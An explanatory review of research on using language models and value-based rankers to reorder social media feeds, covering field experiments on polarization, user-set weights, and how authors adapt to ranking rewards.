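The team used viewing histories that Nielsen, a media monitoring company, collected from American adults in 2021 and 2022. In earlier work, automated accounts had replayed these histories and recorded the top 30 recommendations after each video. The team cut the histories into overlapping sessions of ten watched videos plus the one the person watched next, and kept the 9,848 sessions, from 97 people, that had enough political or social content. The main analysis covers the 5,965 sessions that leaned right, because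 there were too few left-leaning sessions for stable results.

GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8 each received summaries of the ten watched videos and the 30 candidates. None was specially trained for the task. Under a plain prompt, the models had to put the candidates in the order that best matched the viewer's history. Under a constrained prompt, they also had to broaden the range of topics and political views while keeping the list relevant, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

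Each result below is the probability that a video of the kind described ranks above a randomly chosen video of any other kind. A random order would give 0.50. Ranges show the lowest and highest results across the three models.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Plain prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |
| On the viewer's main recent topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
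| Most similar to the next one watched | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |

The plain prompt made recommendations more relevant, but it also favoured videos that shared the viewer's political lean. It moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up with two of the three models, while the constrained prompt moved them down with all three. The constrained prompt also gave a wider spread of political views than the plain prompt, but not measurably wider than YouTube's own order.

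The constraints removed most of the relevance that the plain prompt had gained. Ghasemian and colleagues point out that the constrained lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's, but YouTube's recommender isn't designed to pick the most similar video. In the 1.1% of sessions where the video the person watched next was among the 30 candidates, YouTube ranked it well above chance. Its ranking therefore predicts something about what people will watch that similarity doesn't measure. Nobody watched the reranked lists, so how much the constraints would reduce viewing or satisfaction is unknown.

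The measure of harm is also rough. GPT-4o-mini classified videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and people agreed with 62% of its flags in a test sample. It was also one of the rerankers, so its labels may have favored its own rankings, but the other two models reduced the flagged videos even more.

A prompt is easier to write than a codebook, but it doesn't specify how much weight each signal should get relative to the others. In a separate test, the team made models choose between videos on the viewer's usual topic from the opposing side and videos on other topics from the viewer's own side. With the plain prompt, the models favoured the usual topic for abortion and immigration. For elections, they favoured the viewer's own side, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Changing the model can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that did not move extreme videos up under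 the plain prompt, and it refused 590 of 600 requests when another prompt instructed it to favour partisan content.

This method would be hard to run on a live feed. Each request can contain 40 summaries of up to 150 words, 6,000 words in all, and the model must process a new list for every user. By contrast, a platform can score a post for nuance once, store the result and reuse it for everyone. The constrained prompt also included no instructions about humility or fair statements of opposing views, so the results don't show how well models can rank for those qualities.

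### Letting users set the weights

If nobody can say what λ should be for everyone, users could choose their own. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people a slider for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, running from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The system multiplied each score by the user's weight and added up the results:

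$$\text{score}(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\,v_k(p)$$

Here *v* is the post's score on a value and *w* is the user's weight for that value. If a user sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post with 1 point for tradition ranks equally with a post with 4 points for personal security. The formula uses engagement only to break ties, although the posts come from a feed that X has already ranked by engagement.

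In a first experiment, 141 people compared their usual X feed with one ranked by a single value that mattered to them, without being told which was which. They correctly told the feeds apart in 76% of trials. The 15 people tested on humility did so 87% of the time, but humility in Schwartz's theory means being humble in general and needn't involve admitting the limits of one's knowledge.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one and 50% for guessing. People used the sliders in only one session, and recognising their feed doesn't mean they wanted to keep it.

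A sum of separate weights also can't express a condition, such as wanting more caring posts only when the subject is politics, but a written request can. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people make requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". During training, a language model predicts whether users with various requests would approve of various items, and smaller, faster models learn to imitate those predictions. The recommender then adds the predicted approval to its usual weighted signals. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, this increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction without reducing engagement. A small test with films is weak evidence of how the method would work for political posts, where people disagree about what counts as respectful.

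Personal weights could also let people remove every value they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's settings can move a value's share of the feed from the platform norm. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a wider choice of values, with a library drawn from six value systems, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that it doesn't record which values conflict.

The social network Bluesky goes further and lets users build whole feeds for others to adopt. *Bluesky* (2024) counted 39,639 custom feeds by 18,352 users, while the default feed showed the newest posts from followed accounts. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) examines how creators make these feeds with tools such as SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator. Most feeds select posts by matching keywords. Some creators have moved on to approved lists of accounts or to labels attached to posts,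 and those without technical skills sometimes had to ask for help.

Keyword filters can find posts about housing, but they can't separate nuanced posts from rants. An approved list of careful authors would work better, though someone has to maintain it, and it would include those authors' worst posts too. Of the three tools, only Graze also offers machine learning, which could in principle score individual posts. Cheng and colleagues propose letting users copy and modify an audited recommender, then compare its feed side by side with others. Users could then see how a higher λ would change their own feed before adopting it.

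## What field experiments found

Jia and colleagues tested their ranking on mock feeds. Two later experiments reranked people's real feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. One moved a single kind of post up or down on X for a week, and the other compared five rankers on three platforms over several months.

### Fewer or more hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for the same eight anti-democratic attitudes in live feeds. A language model counted how many each political post expressed, and the team treated posts with four or more as hostile.

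The participants were Democrats and Republicans who agreed to use X daily in a desktop browser and whose For You feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days and then changed them for seven. The team ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In the first, which 727 people completed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, which 529 people completed, it inserted hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, and treated participants saw 23% more.

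The day after the experiment, participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). These intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extend almost to zero, so either effect could be tiny. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the team had predicted, which is harder to attribute to chance. Few participants could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

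In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on scales of 0 to 100. People shown more of them felt angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. The survey after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions. The team didn't check weeks later whether the warmer feelings towards the other party had lasted.

These participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and before treatment 32% of the posts they viewed were political and about 11% were hostile. The first experiment moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day, although the median was 22. The feed of someone who uses X mainly for football would have far fewer hostile posts to move down.

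The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent or on rates of liking and reposting. The paper appeared in *Science* a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The earlier null result is therefore weak evidence that demoting hostile posts does not reduce engagement.

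### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The larger experiment, by Stray and colleagues, tested rankers that mostly promote or add posts. The team chose three through a peer-reviewed competition and two others itself. Those two rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, which also helped fund the rankers and had staff help build them.

| Group | What happened to the feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The platform's own order stayed | 2,729 |
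| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments rose if they scored well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, but posts and comments also fell for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that defied political stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed | 1,391 |
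| Diverse Approval | Posts that a language model expected both parties to value replaced other political posts | 1,433 |
| Add News | News stories matched to the user's interests joined the feed | 1,444 |

These numbers add up to 9,709, more than the reported sample of 9,386 people, apparently because they include everyone who kept the extension for a week, even those who didn't complete the first survey.

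The paper's main text describes one of the bridging rankers as promoting nuance, but according to the supplement, the team removed the nuance classifier, which had mostly been detecting long comments, from both. No ranker isolated humility or steelmanning either. A high curiosity score might accompany humility, but curiosity made up only a sixth of the bridging rankers' positive weight. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to find surprises, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California, and a post can contain one without stating anyone's argument fairly.

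More than 250,000 people started the survey that screened for Chrome users whose social media use was at least 30% on a desktop computer. About 17,000 installed the extension, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X, and just over half of them kept it for a week. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of the final sample. Recruitment cost over $400,000.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Everyone had at least two weeks without any reranking. The bridging rankers started on 6 September. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election, and shortly before the January inauguration.

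To estimate the effect on survey answers, Stray and colleagues compared how people in the treated and control groups changed:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y* is person *i*'s answer in survey *t*, α captures that person's usual level, and δ captures anything that changed for everybody, such as the election result. *D* is 1 if the person's ranker had started by survey *t* and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ranker. The last term is random error.

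The polarization index combined two gaps in how people felt about their own party and the other party, one in their thermometer ratings and one in how comfortable they were having friends in each.

### A small average effect

With all five rankers pooled, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarization of about 0.6 points a year. By that measure, the narrowing equals two and a half years of increase.

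The fall in the index was significant at the 5% level, but the thermometer result alone was not. People warmed slightly towards the other party and cooled towards their own by a similar amount, but neither change was significant by itself. Cooling towards one's own party lowers affective polarization by definition, although it isn't what most people hope for from bridging.

General trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. On the questionnaire, 100 meant that "you can't be too careful" with people, so this is a rise only if the team reversed the scale before analysing the answers.

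The experiment found no clear change in most other outcomes, including well-being, support for partisan violence, news knowledge and empathy with the other party. Empathy is the most relevant of these outcomes because bridging aims at understanding, and one of the two empathy questions asked whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. But the empathy estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed an improvement larger than its effect on polarization.

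The news quiz, which asked people to tell true headlines from altered ones, was more informative for Add News. The result makes a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. However, the stories in the feed were matched to each user's interests, while the quiz covered national politics, so it may have missed some of what users learned.

When a study tests many outcomes, some are likely to look significant by chance. The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance and reported no correction for testing so many. The reported standard errors imply a p-value of roughly 0.02 for polarization, meaning that a result at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the rankers had no effect. A strict correction multiplies the p-value by ten, to roughly 0.2, which is not significant.

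That correction is probably too strict. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, so polarization was the natural outcome to look at first, and all five estimates showed a reduction. However, the rankers shared one control group, so if that group happened to become more polarized for an unrelated reason, all five would appear to reduce polarization.

### Results for each ranker

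The table gives polarization and user experience in standard deviations, and active time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Time on X | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
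| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |

Promoting bridging qualities alone had no significant effect on polarization, while promoting them and demoting toxic posts did. But the two bridging rankers did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that the demotion made the difference, though the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues makes that plausible. Judging by the standard errors and group sizes, two rankers would have had to differ significantly by about 0.04, which is about as large as the biggest effect any ranker had. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own summary, reports that the study lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart.

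There was also no ranker that only demoted toxic posts, so if the combined ranker did work better, we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from promoting compassion and curiosity.

The same caution applies to Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the signal behind Community Notes. Its interval runs from a reduction of about 0.046 to an increase of 0.024, so it could have worked as well as Add News. It also relied on a language model's largely unchecked predictions of what each party would value, so a ranker that used actual ratings from both parties might do better or worse.

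According to the paper's abstract, "bridging content can improve some societal outcomes", but the results by ranker support this only weakly. The two rankers that relied most directly on bridging, Uprank Bridging and Diverse Approval, had the smallest effects. The significant reductions came from a ranker that also penalised hostility and from one that inserted news without scoring it for bridging. Combining the two bridging rankers gave a reduction of 0.029, which was not significant at the 5% level.

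Add News has some support from an earlier experiment, cited by Stray and colleagues, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side and polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. However, Gauthier and colleagues found the same polarization with X's chronological and algorithmic feeds, even though the chronological feed contained more than twice as much news. The results may differ because Add News chose reliable outlets from across the spectrum instead of those a user already followed. X's two feeds also differed in many ways besides the amount of news.

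These two successes are less secure than their asterisks indicate, because a strict correction for testing five rankers would leave both close to the 5% significance threshold. The bridging rankers also started a month earlier than the other three and, unlike them, reordered comments and replies as well as the main feed. Ranking all five by effect size would partly reflect these differences in timing and scope.

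Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated ideas about opponents. Its users ended up believing that the other party was slightly more supportive of violence, by 0.07 standard deviations, although that result just missed statistical significance. A post about a politician breaking with their party may make the politician look exceptional without changing what readers think of the rest of the party.

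### Time on the platforms

In the pooled results, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants averaged only about 3 minutes a day on X, 5.6 on Facebook and 1.8 on Reddit while the extension was recording, so time rose by about 11% on X and fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", fits the figures only for X.

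It is also uncertain whether the increase on X holds for all five rankers combined. The pooled figure matches the figure for the two bridging rankers combined to three decimal places, and the pooled figures for the other platforms match almost as closely. A simple average of the five separate effects on X would be about 0.13 minutes.

The statistical model may explain the match. For time on the platforms, it compares people on the same date and the same number of days from the start of treatment. It mostly counts the control group's days from when the bridging rankers started, so the three rankers that started a month later would have had few matching controls. The pooled polarization figure doesn't seem to have this problem, because it comes from the simpler survey model and is close to the average of the five rankers.

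Chance differences between the groups before treatment could explain part of the pattern. The control group initially spent about 16% more time on X than the treated groups and about 9% less on Facebook. If use then declined by the same percentage in every group, for instance because people stopped using the extension, the control group would have lost more minutes on X and fewer on Facebook. Comparing changes in minutes would then make the rankers appear to raise time on X and lower it on Facebook, even if they had no effect. However, the initial differences were not statistically significant, and this explanation doesn't fit the Reddit results.

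Diverse Approval is the clearest exception to the overall pattern. It reduced time on X by about a sixth, and likes, shares and other actions there by about a quarter. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts but increased those actions by almost 40%, so the choice of replacement posts must matter. Diverse Approval drew many of its posts from governors, members of Congress and civic organizations. Those posts may have been dull, but the team reports no test of that. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

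### A slightly worse experience

An index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It covered whether people had recently learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, seen something bad for the world or been affected negatively by something they saw. The statistical evidence for this drop is stronger than for the effect on polarization, and the drop would remain significant after the strict correction for testing ten outcomes.

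Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news lowers people's mood, that posts that contradict their beliefs are unpleasant, and that these rankers may have replaced posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed no posts, although each story it inserted pushed other posts down. Replacing posts also doesn't seem harmful in itself, because Diverse Approval replaced political posts without a measurable decline in experience.

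One of the two rankers that reduced polarization made people's experience measurably worse. The other, the combined bridging ranker, did not, so it looks more attractive, but its advantage on experience could be partly luck. According to the project's summary, the rankers never went through a cycle of user testing, which a platform would normally do before changing its feed. Some of the harm may have come from clumsy choices of posts that a few rounds of testing would have caught.

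### Comparison with one-off treatments

Researchers have also tried to reduce partisan animosity without changing feeds, for example by having people talk to an opponent, watch an advert or take a quiz that corrects their beliefs about the other side. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined the results of 77 such treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect faded within two weeks. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, treatments built on real dialogue worked best but are hard to offer to many people.

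The three headline figures of 5.4, 2.1 and 1.5 points do not all measure the same thing, so ranking them would be a mistake. The 2.1 from Piccardi and colleagues is a change in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 from Stray and colleagues is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and about half of it seems to come from people cooling towards their own. That rough split would mean warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 points, a third of the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' shorter experiment.

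Participants in the shorter experiment also spent about 15 times as long on X each day as those in the larger one. The team had screened the shorter experiment's participants for political feeds, and it surveyed them the day after treatment ended. Among people in the larger experiment who had not used X beforehand, polarization fell by 0.015, which was not significant. This would be consistent with an effect that depends mainly on X, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that.

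The main argument for ranking over one-off treatments is that a platform can keep it running for everyone. Stray and colleagues call their effects sustainable, and *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and possibly compounding. The experiment doesn't show that the effects last or grow, because its model estimates a single β for both follow-up surveys. An effect that appeared in November and faded by January could give the same result as one that grew.

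The first follow-up also had more responses, 5,700 compared with 3,739. It came early for three of the rankers, which had been running for three to five weeks on X and Reddit and about one or two weeks on Facebook. The paper supports its claim about lasting effects by citing industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Separate estimates for November and January would test that claim more directly, and the team already has the data.

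### People who left and feeds that didn't change

Dropout was heavy, but the comparison between the groups still looks sound for the people who stayed. Most of the people who removed the extension did so in the first week, before any reranking, so dislike of the rankers can't have caused those removals. Later, 53% of the sample answered at least one follow-up survey, with similar rates in every group. The people who stayed may still differ from the many who never joined or soon left, who perhaps had less patience for surveys or less interest in politics.

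The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people read social media. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded less than nine minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. Treated participants therefore spent most of their social media time reading unaltered feeds. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform changed its mobile app too. It's hard to guess how much larger, because ten times the exposure wouldn't necessarily produce ten times the effect. The decline in user experience might also grow.

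Neither experiment changed the feeds of participants' friends or of the strangers who replied to them. If people who become less hostile also share fewer hostile posts, changing everyone's feed would have a further effect that neither study could detect. Professional authors also had no reason to change what they posted for a few thousand readers. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million of their participants' posts and comments, which could show whether reranked feeds changed how people wrote, but they hadn't analysed the text when they published these results.

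## How authors adapt to the reward

The field experiments gave authors no reason to change what they posted. Authors would have a reason if a platform rewarded humility in everyone's feed. Some might think harder before posting, and others might just add phrases that sound humble.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people can gain by raising the proxy. Suppose a classifier learns from old posts that "I may be wrong" often accompanies careful thought. When the phrase brought no reward, mostly people with real doubts wrote it. Once it brings readers, everyone has a reason to write it, so it no longer separates careful authors from careless ones, even if the classifier still detects it perfectly.

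Some authors improve in response to a reward. Someone who wants a higher nuance score might look up the main objection to their view and find that it's a good one. The post is then better, even if the author only wanted more readers. Authors can also imitate nuance, which raises the score without changing the quality it was supposed to measure. Whether a platform gets improvement or imitation depends largely on which takes the author less effort.

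### A model of cheap markers

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A post's score depends on its real quality, *q*, and on surface markers such as "I may be wrong", *m*. Both run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=0.8q+0.2m$$

Quality costs the author 5*q*² in effort and markers cost 0.25*m*². The author chooses *q* and *m* to maximise the score minus the cost:

$$0.8q+0.2m-5q^2-0.25m^2$$

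An author benefits from adding quality until the effort of adding a little more equals the extra reward. This happens when 0.8 = 10*q*, so *q* = 0.08. For markers, the same condition is 0.2 = 0.5*m*, so *m* = 0.40. The score is then 0.144, with 0.064 from quality and 0.080 from markers. Markers make up 56% of the score, although they have only a fifth of the weight.

A feature with weight *w* that takes effort *kx*² adds *w*²/2*k* to the score. Quality has four times the weight of markers, which multiplies its contribution by 16, but it also takes 20 times as much effort. Markers therefore add slightly more to the score than quality does.

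Language models make markers cheaper still, because an author can ask for a humbler version of a finished post.

| Cost of markers | Quality | Markers | Score | Share from markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25*m*² | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 56% |
| 0.125*m*² | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 71% |
| 0.10*m*² or less | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.264 | 76% |

The score nearly doubles while quality stays the same. Once every author who uses a language model has reached the maximum for markers, the markers no longer affect how those authors' posts rank against each other, but they put anyone who writes without a model at a disadvantage. To score 0.264 with no markers, an author would need a quality of 0.33, which takes about 17 times the effort the others spend on quality.

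Language models could also reduce the effort that quality takes, for example by finding the strongest objection or checking a figure. If they halved that effort, the author would choose a quality of 0.16 instead of 0.08. But rewording seems easier for them than improving quality. Isley and colleagues used a model to make comments much more receptive while almost always keeping each comment's verdict.

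### A trial of feedback before posting

D'Alonzo and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether feedback makes people write more humbly. They recruited American social media users to discuss abortion, climate change or immigration on a mock version of Reddit. Participants commented on two posts that opposed their views, and chatbots replied in character, though participants knew they were bots. The analysis covers the 355 of 513 enrolled participants who finished every part and passed the attention checks.

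About half the participants in D'Alonzo and colleagues' study received feedback before posting. A draft was posted immediately if the team's GPT-4.1 classifier judged it humble. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 suggested an improvement and supplied a rewritten comment, and the participant could post the original, the rewrite or something in between. The team also varied whether the bots were instructed to be humble, neutral or arrogant.

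The table shows the effect of feedback compared with no feedback, and of humble and arrogant bots compared with neutral ones. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Feedback | Humble bots | Arrogant bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured humility (−1 to 1) | +0.25* | +0.10* | −0.12* |
| Change in self-reported humility (10-point scale) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.23* |
| Comments per person | −0.13 | +0.71 | +0.35 |

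One reading is that the feedback improved people's conduct, since it explained what a draft lacked and may have made some participants reconsider. The classifier also seems to measure more than phrasing, because people who had rated themselves humbler beforehand wrote higher-scoring comments. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that self-reported humility may take longer to change, or that people didn't think their behaviour towards bots reflected on their character.

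The feedback may instead have improved only the wording, and the trial's design makes this more likely. GPT-4.1 wrote the rewrites, with instructions to add a missing sign of humility and otherwise restate what the participant was trying to say. A participant could raise their score by posting the rewrite unchanged. The classifier that triggered the feedback also scored the outcome, so the trial can't show whether human readers would have found the comments humbler.

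The team kept people's drafts as well as their posted comments to check whether people were learning to write more humbly. If first drafts became humbler during the session, people were probably learning from the advice. If only the posted comments improved, the improvement probably came from the rewrites.

People also wrote more humbly among humble bots and more arrogantly among arrogant ones. This effect is smaller but harder to attribute to the rewrites, because the bots didn't edit anyone's comments. People may have been copying the bots' phrases, but the result suggests that a feed could make replies humbler by showing humble posts, even without rewarding the people who reply.

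The comment count is weak evidence that humility doesn't reduce engagement. People wrote about seven comments each, and the estimate is compatible with a drop of about a tenth. The rules required at least four comments, and the count leaves out people who didn't finish, including many who quit because they found their conversation with arrogant bots too toxic.

### Responses to past ranking changes

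Nobody in the trial gained readers by sounding humble. Facebook's 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions update did reward authors with readers, but for prompting interaction. The company's internal measure of success gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe internal documents in which publishers and political parties said they had adapted to Facebook's update. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the update had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but ultimately used what worked.

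These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its attacks. The analyst Dominik Batorski checked public data on Polish parties for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. Negative posts did become more likely to spread widely after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing party's main page became more positive after the update. Batorski looked only at official pages, so the parties may have moved their attacks elsewhere.

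Authors can also respond by posting less. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected 193 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. In the year after the update, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than a statistical forecast based on earlier trends, enough to raise a share of 18% to about 21%. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the increase came from a fall in other posts.

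Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. It seems more likely that non-political pages lost readers and posted less. The researchers acknowledge that elections and other changes at Facebook could also have affected the political share of posts. When Facebook deliberately demoted political posts in 2021, that share didn't measurably change.

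The evidence from Twitter is mixed too. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and members who got more of them for incivility became more uncivil. However, *Blameocracy* (2025) found no jump in politicians' tweets assigning blame or credit when Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in February 2016. That test compared short periods before and after the change, so it could have missed a gradual response.

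In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that as people gradually learn from ranking which messages spread, what everyone has available to read changes too. This could explain why short experiments on readers find little effect, but it also makes the effect hard to separate from everything else that changes over several years.

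People can also learn from better rewards. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that rewarding users for sharing accurate information reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement. Accuracy is harder to fake than a humble tone if the people giving the reward can check the facts.

### Competition between authors

Several researchers have used game theory to work out what authors would post if each tried to reach as many readers as possible. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no author can reach more readers by changing only their own strategy.

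Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, represent each reader *c* and each author's post *s* as a list of numbers. The more closely the two lists match, the likelier the recommender is to show the post. The probability that a reader sees author *i*'s post is

$$p_i(c)=\frac{e^{\langle c,s_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle c,s_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

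The angle brackets stand for how well a reader and a post match, and τ controls exploration, which is how often the recommender shows posts other than the best match. Suppose two posts match a reader at 0.8 and 0.6. The better match appears 88% of the time when τ is 0.1, but only 55% of the time when τ is 1.

Authors specialise when exploration is low, because an exact match wins nearly all of a reader's attention. When exploration is high, no author can win a group of readers outright, so each does best by writing for the average reader. A lot of exploration therefore makes the posts more alike in this model, although platforms often explore to give unfamiliar posts a chance.

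Hron and colleagues also explain why ordinary A/B tests, which give different users different rankings, miss these effects. An author's posts reach users in both groups, so the platform can't easily assign authors to one ranking. Authors also take time to adapt. The team proposes calculating the likely equilibrium before launching a new ranking.

In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) train the recommender to anticipate how authors will change their posts. They point out that reranking can make a list more varied without making the available posts more varied. In simulations, including one based on Yelp restaurant data, their method encouraged authors to produce more diverse content, whereas a recommender that ignored authors' responses could make content more uniform. The simulated authors followed a known formula, but a platform would have to estimate how real authors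 behave.

In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), authors can use tricks that attract engagement but annoy readers. Readers leave if a post is too annoying for its quality, so an author who uses more tricks must also raise the post's quality. In one version, a post with a trick level of 1 needs no quality to keep its readers, but a post at level 3 needs a quality of 2. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what people read, because authors use fewer tricks and have less annoyance to make up for.

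Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between tricks and quality using survey data on tweets shown to 1,730 people. They treated an author's anger as the trick and likes as a sign of quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. These figures are weak support for the link, since anger may attract likes regardless of a tweet's quality.

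Their result also depends on readers disliking clickbait. Few people will leave a post because it includes "I may be wrong", so its author doesn't need to compensate with higher quality. In the marker model above, making markers easier to add left quality unchanged. The clickbait model would fit humility better if readers grew tired of stock phrases.

### Likely distortions

Each way of measuring quality encourages its own kind of imitation. The distortions below are predictions from the incentives, with invented examples.

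Rewarding approval from a diverse audience favours bland posts. An author who writes "every citizen deserves a fair vote" will offend fewer people than one who explains a position on photo identification for voters. Authors may stop writing about voting altogether if posts about gardens reliably earn more approval.

A nuance score could encourage false balance, giving a weak objection more standing than the evidence supports. Someone might write, "Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers live to 90, so the picture is complicated." Both facts are true, but the conclusion is misleading. A classifier that rewards qualifications could score this post higher than a plain statement that smoking causes cancer.

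Authors who want credit for steelmanning could present a weak version of an opposing view as the strongest one. For example, an opponent of rent control might write, "The best case for rent control is that tenants would like to pay less," and then dismiss it in a sentence. The quoted sentence sounds fair, and readers who already oppose rent control may not know any better arguments. They could come away more confident that the other side has no good case, which is worse than if the post had never mentioned the opposing view. Supporters of rent control would notice the problem, but a classifier based on respectful wording might not detect it.

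An author could even quote a real supporter who makes a poor argument, which might still pass an ideological Turing test.

### Defences and what they cost in transparency

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. A platform can still reduce the reward for imitation, but some methods of doing so make the ranking harder for outsiders to check.

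The simplest defence is to hide the measure. If secrecy doubled the effort of adding useful markers in the model above, from 0.25*m*² to 0.5*m*², authors would use half as many and the markers' share of the score would fall from 56% to 38%. But authors can learn a lot about the measure by watching which posts do well, as BuzzFeed and the Polish parties did. Large publishers have more data and staff for this than ordinary users, so secrecy may help them most.

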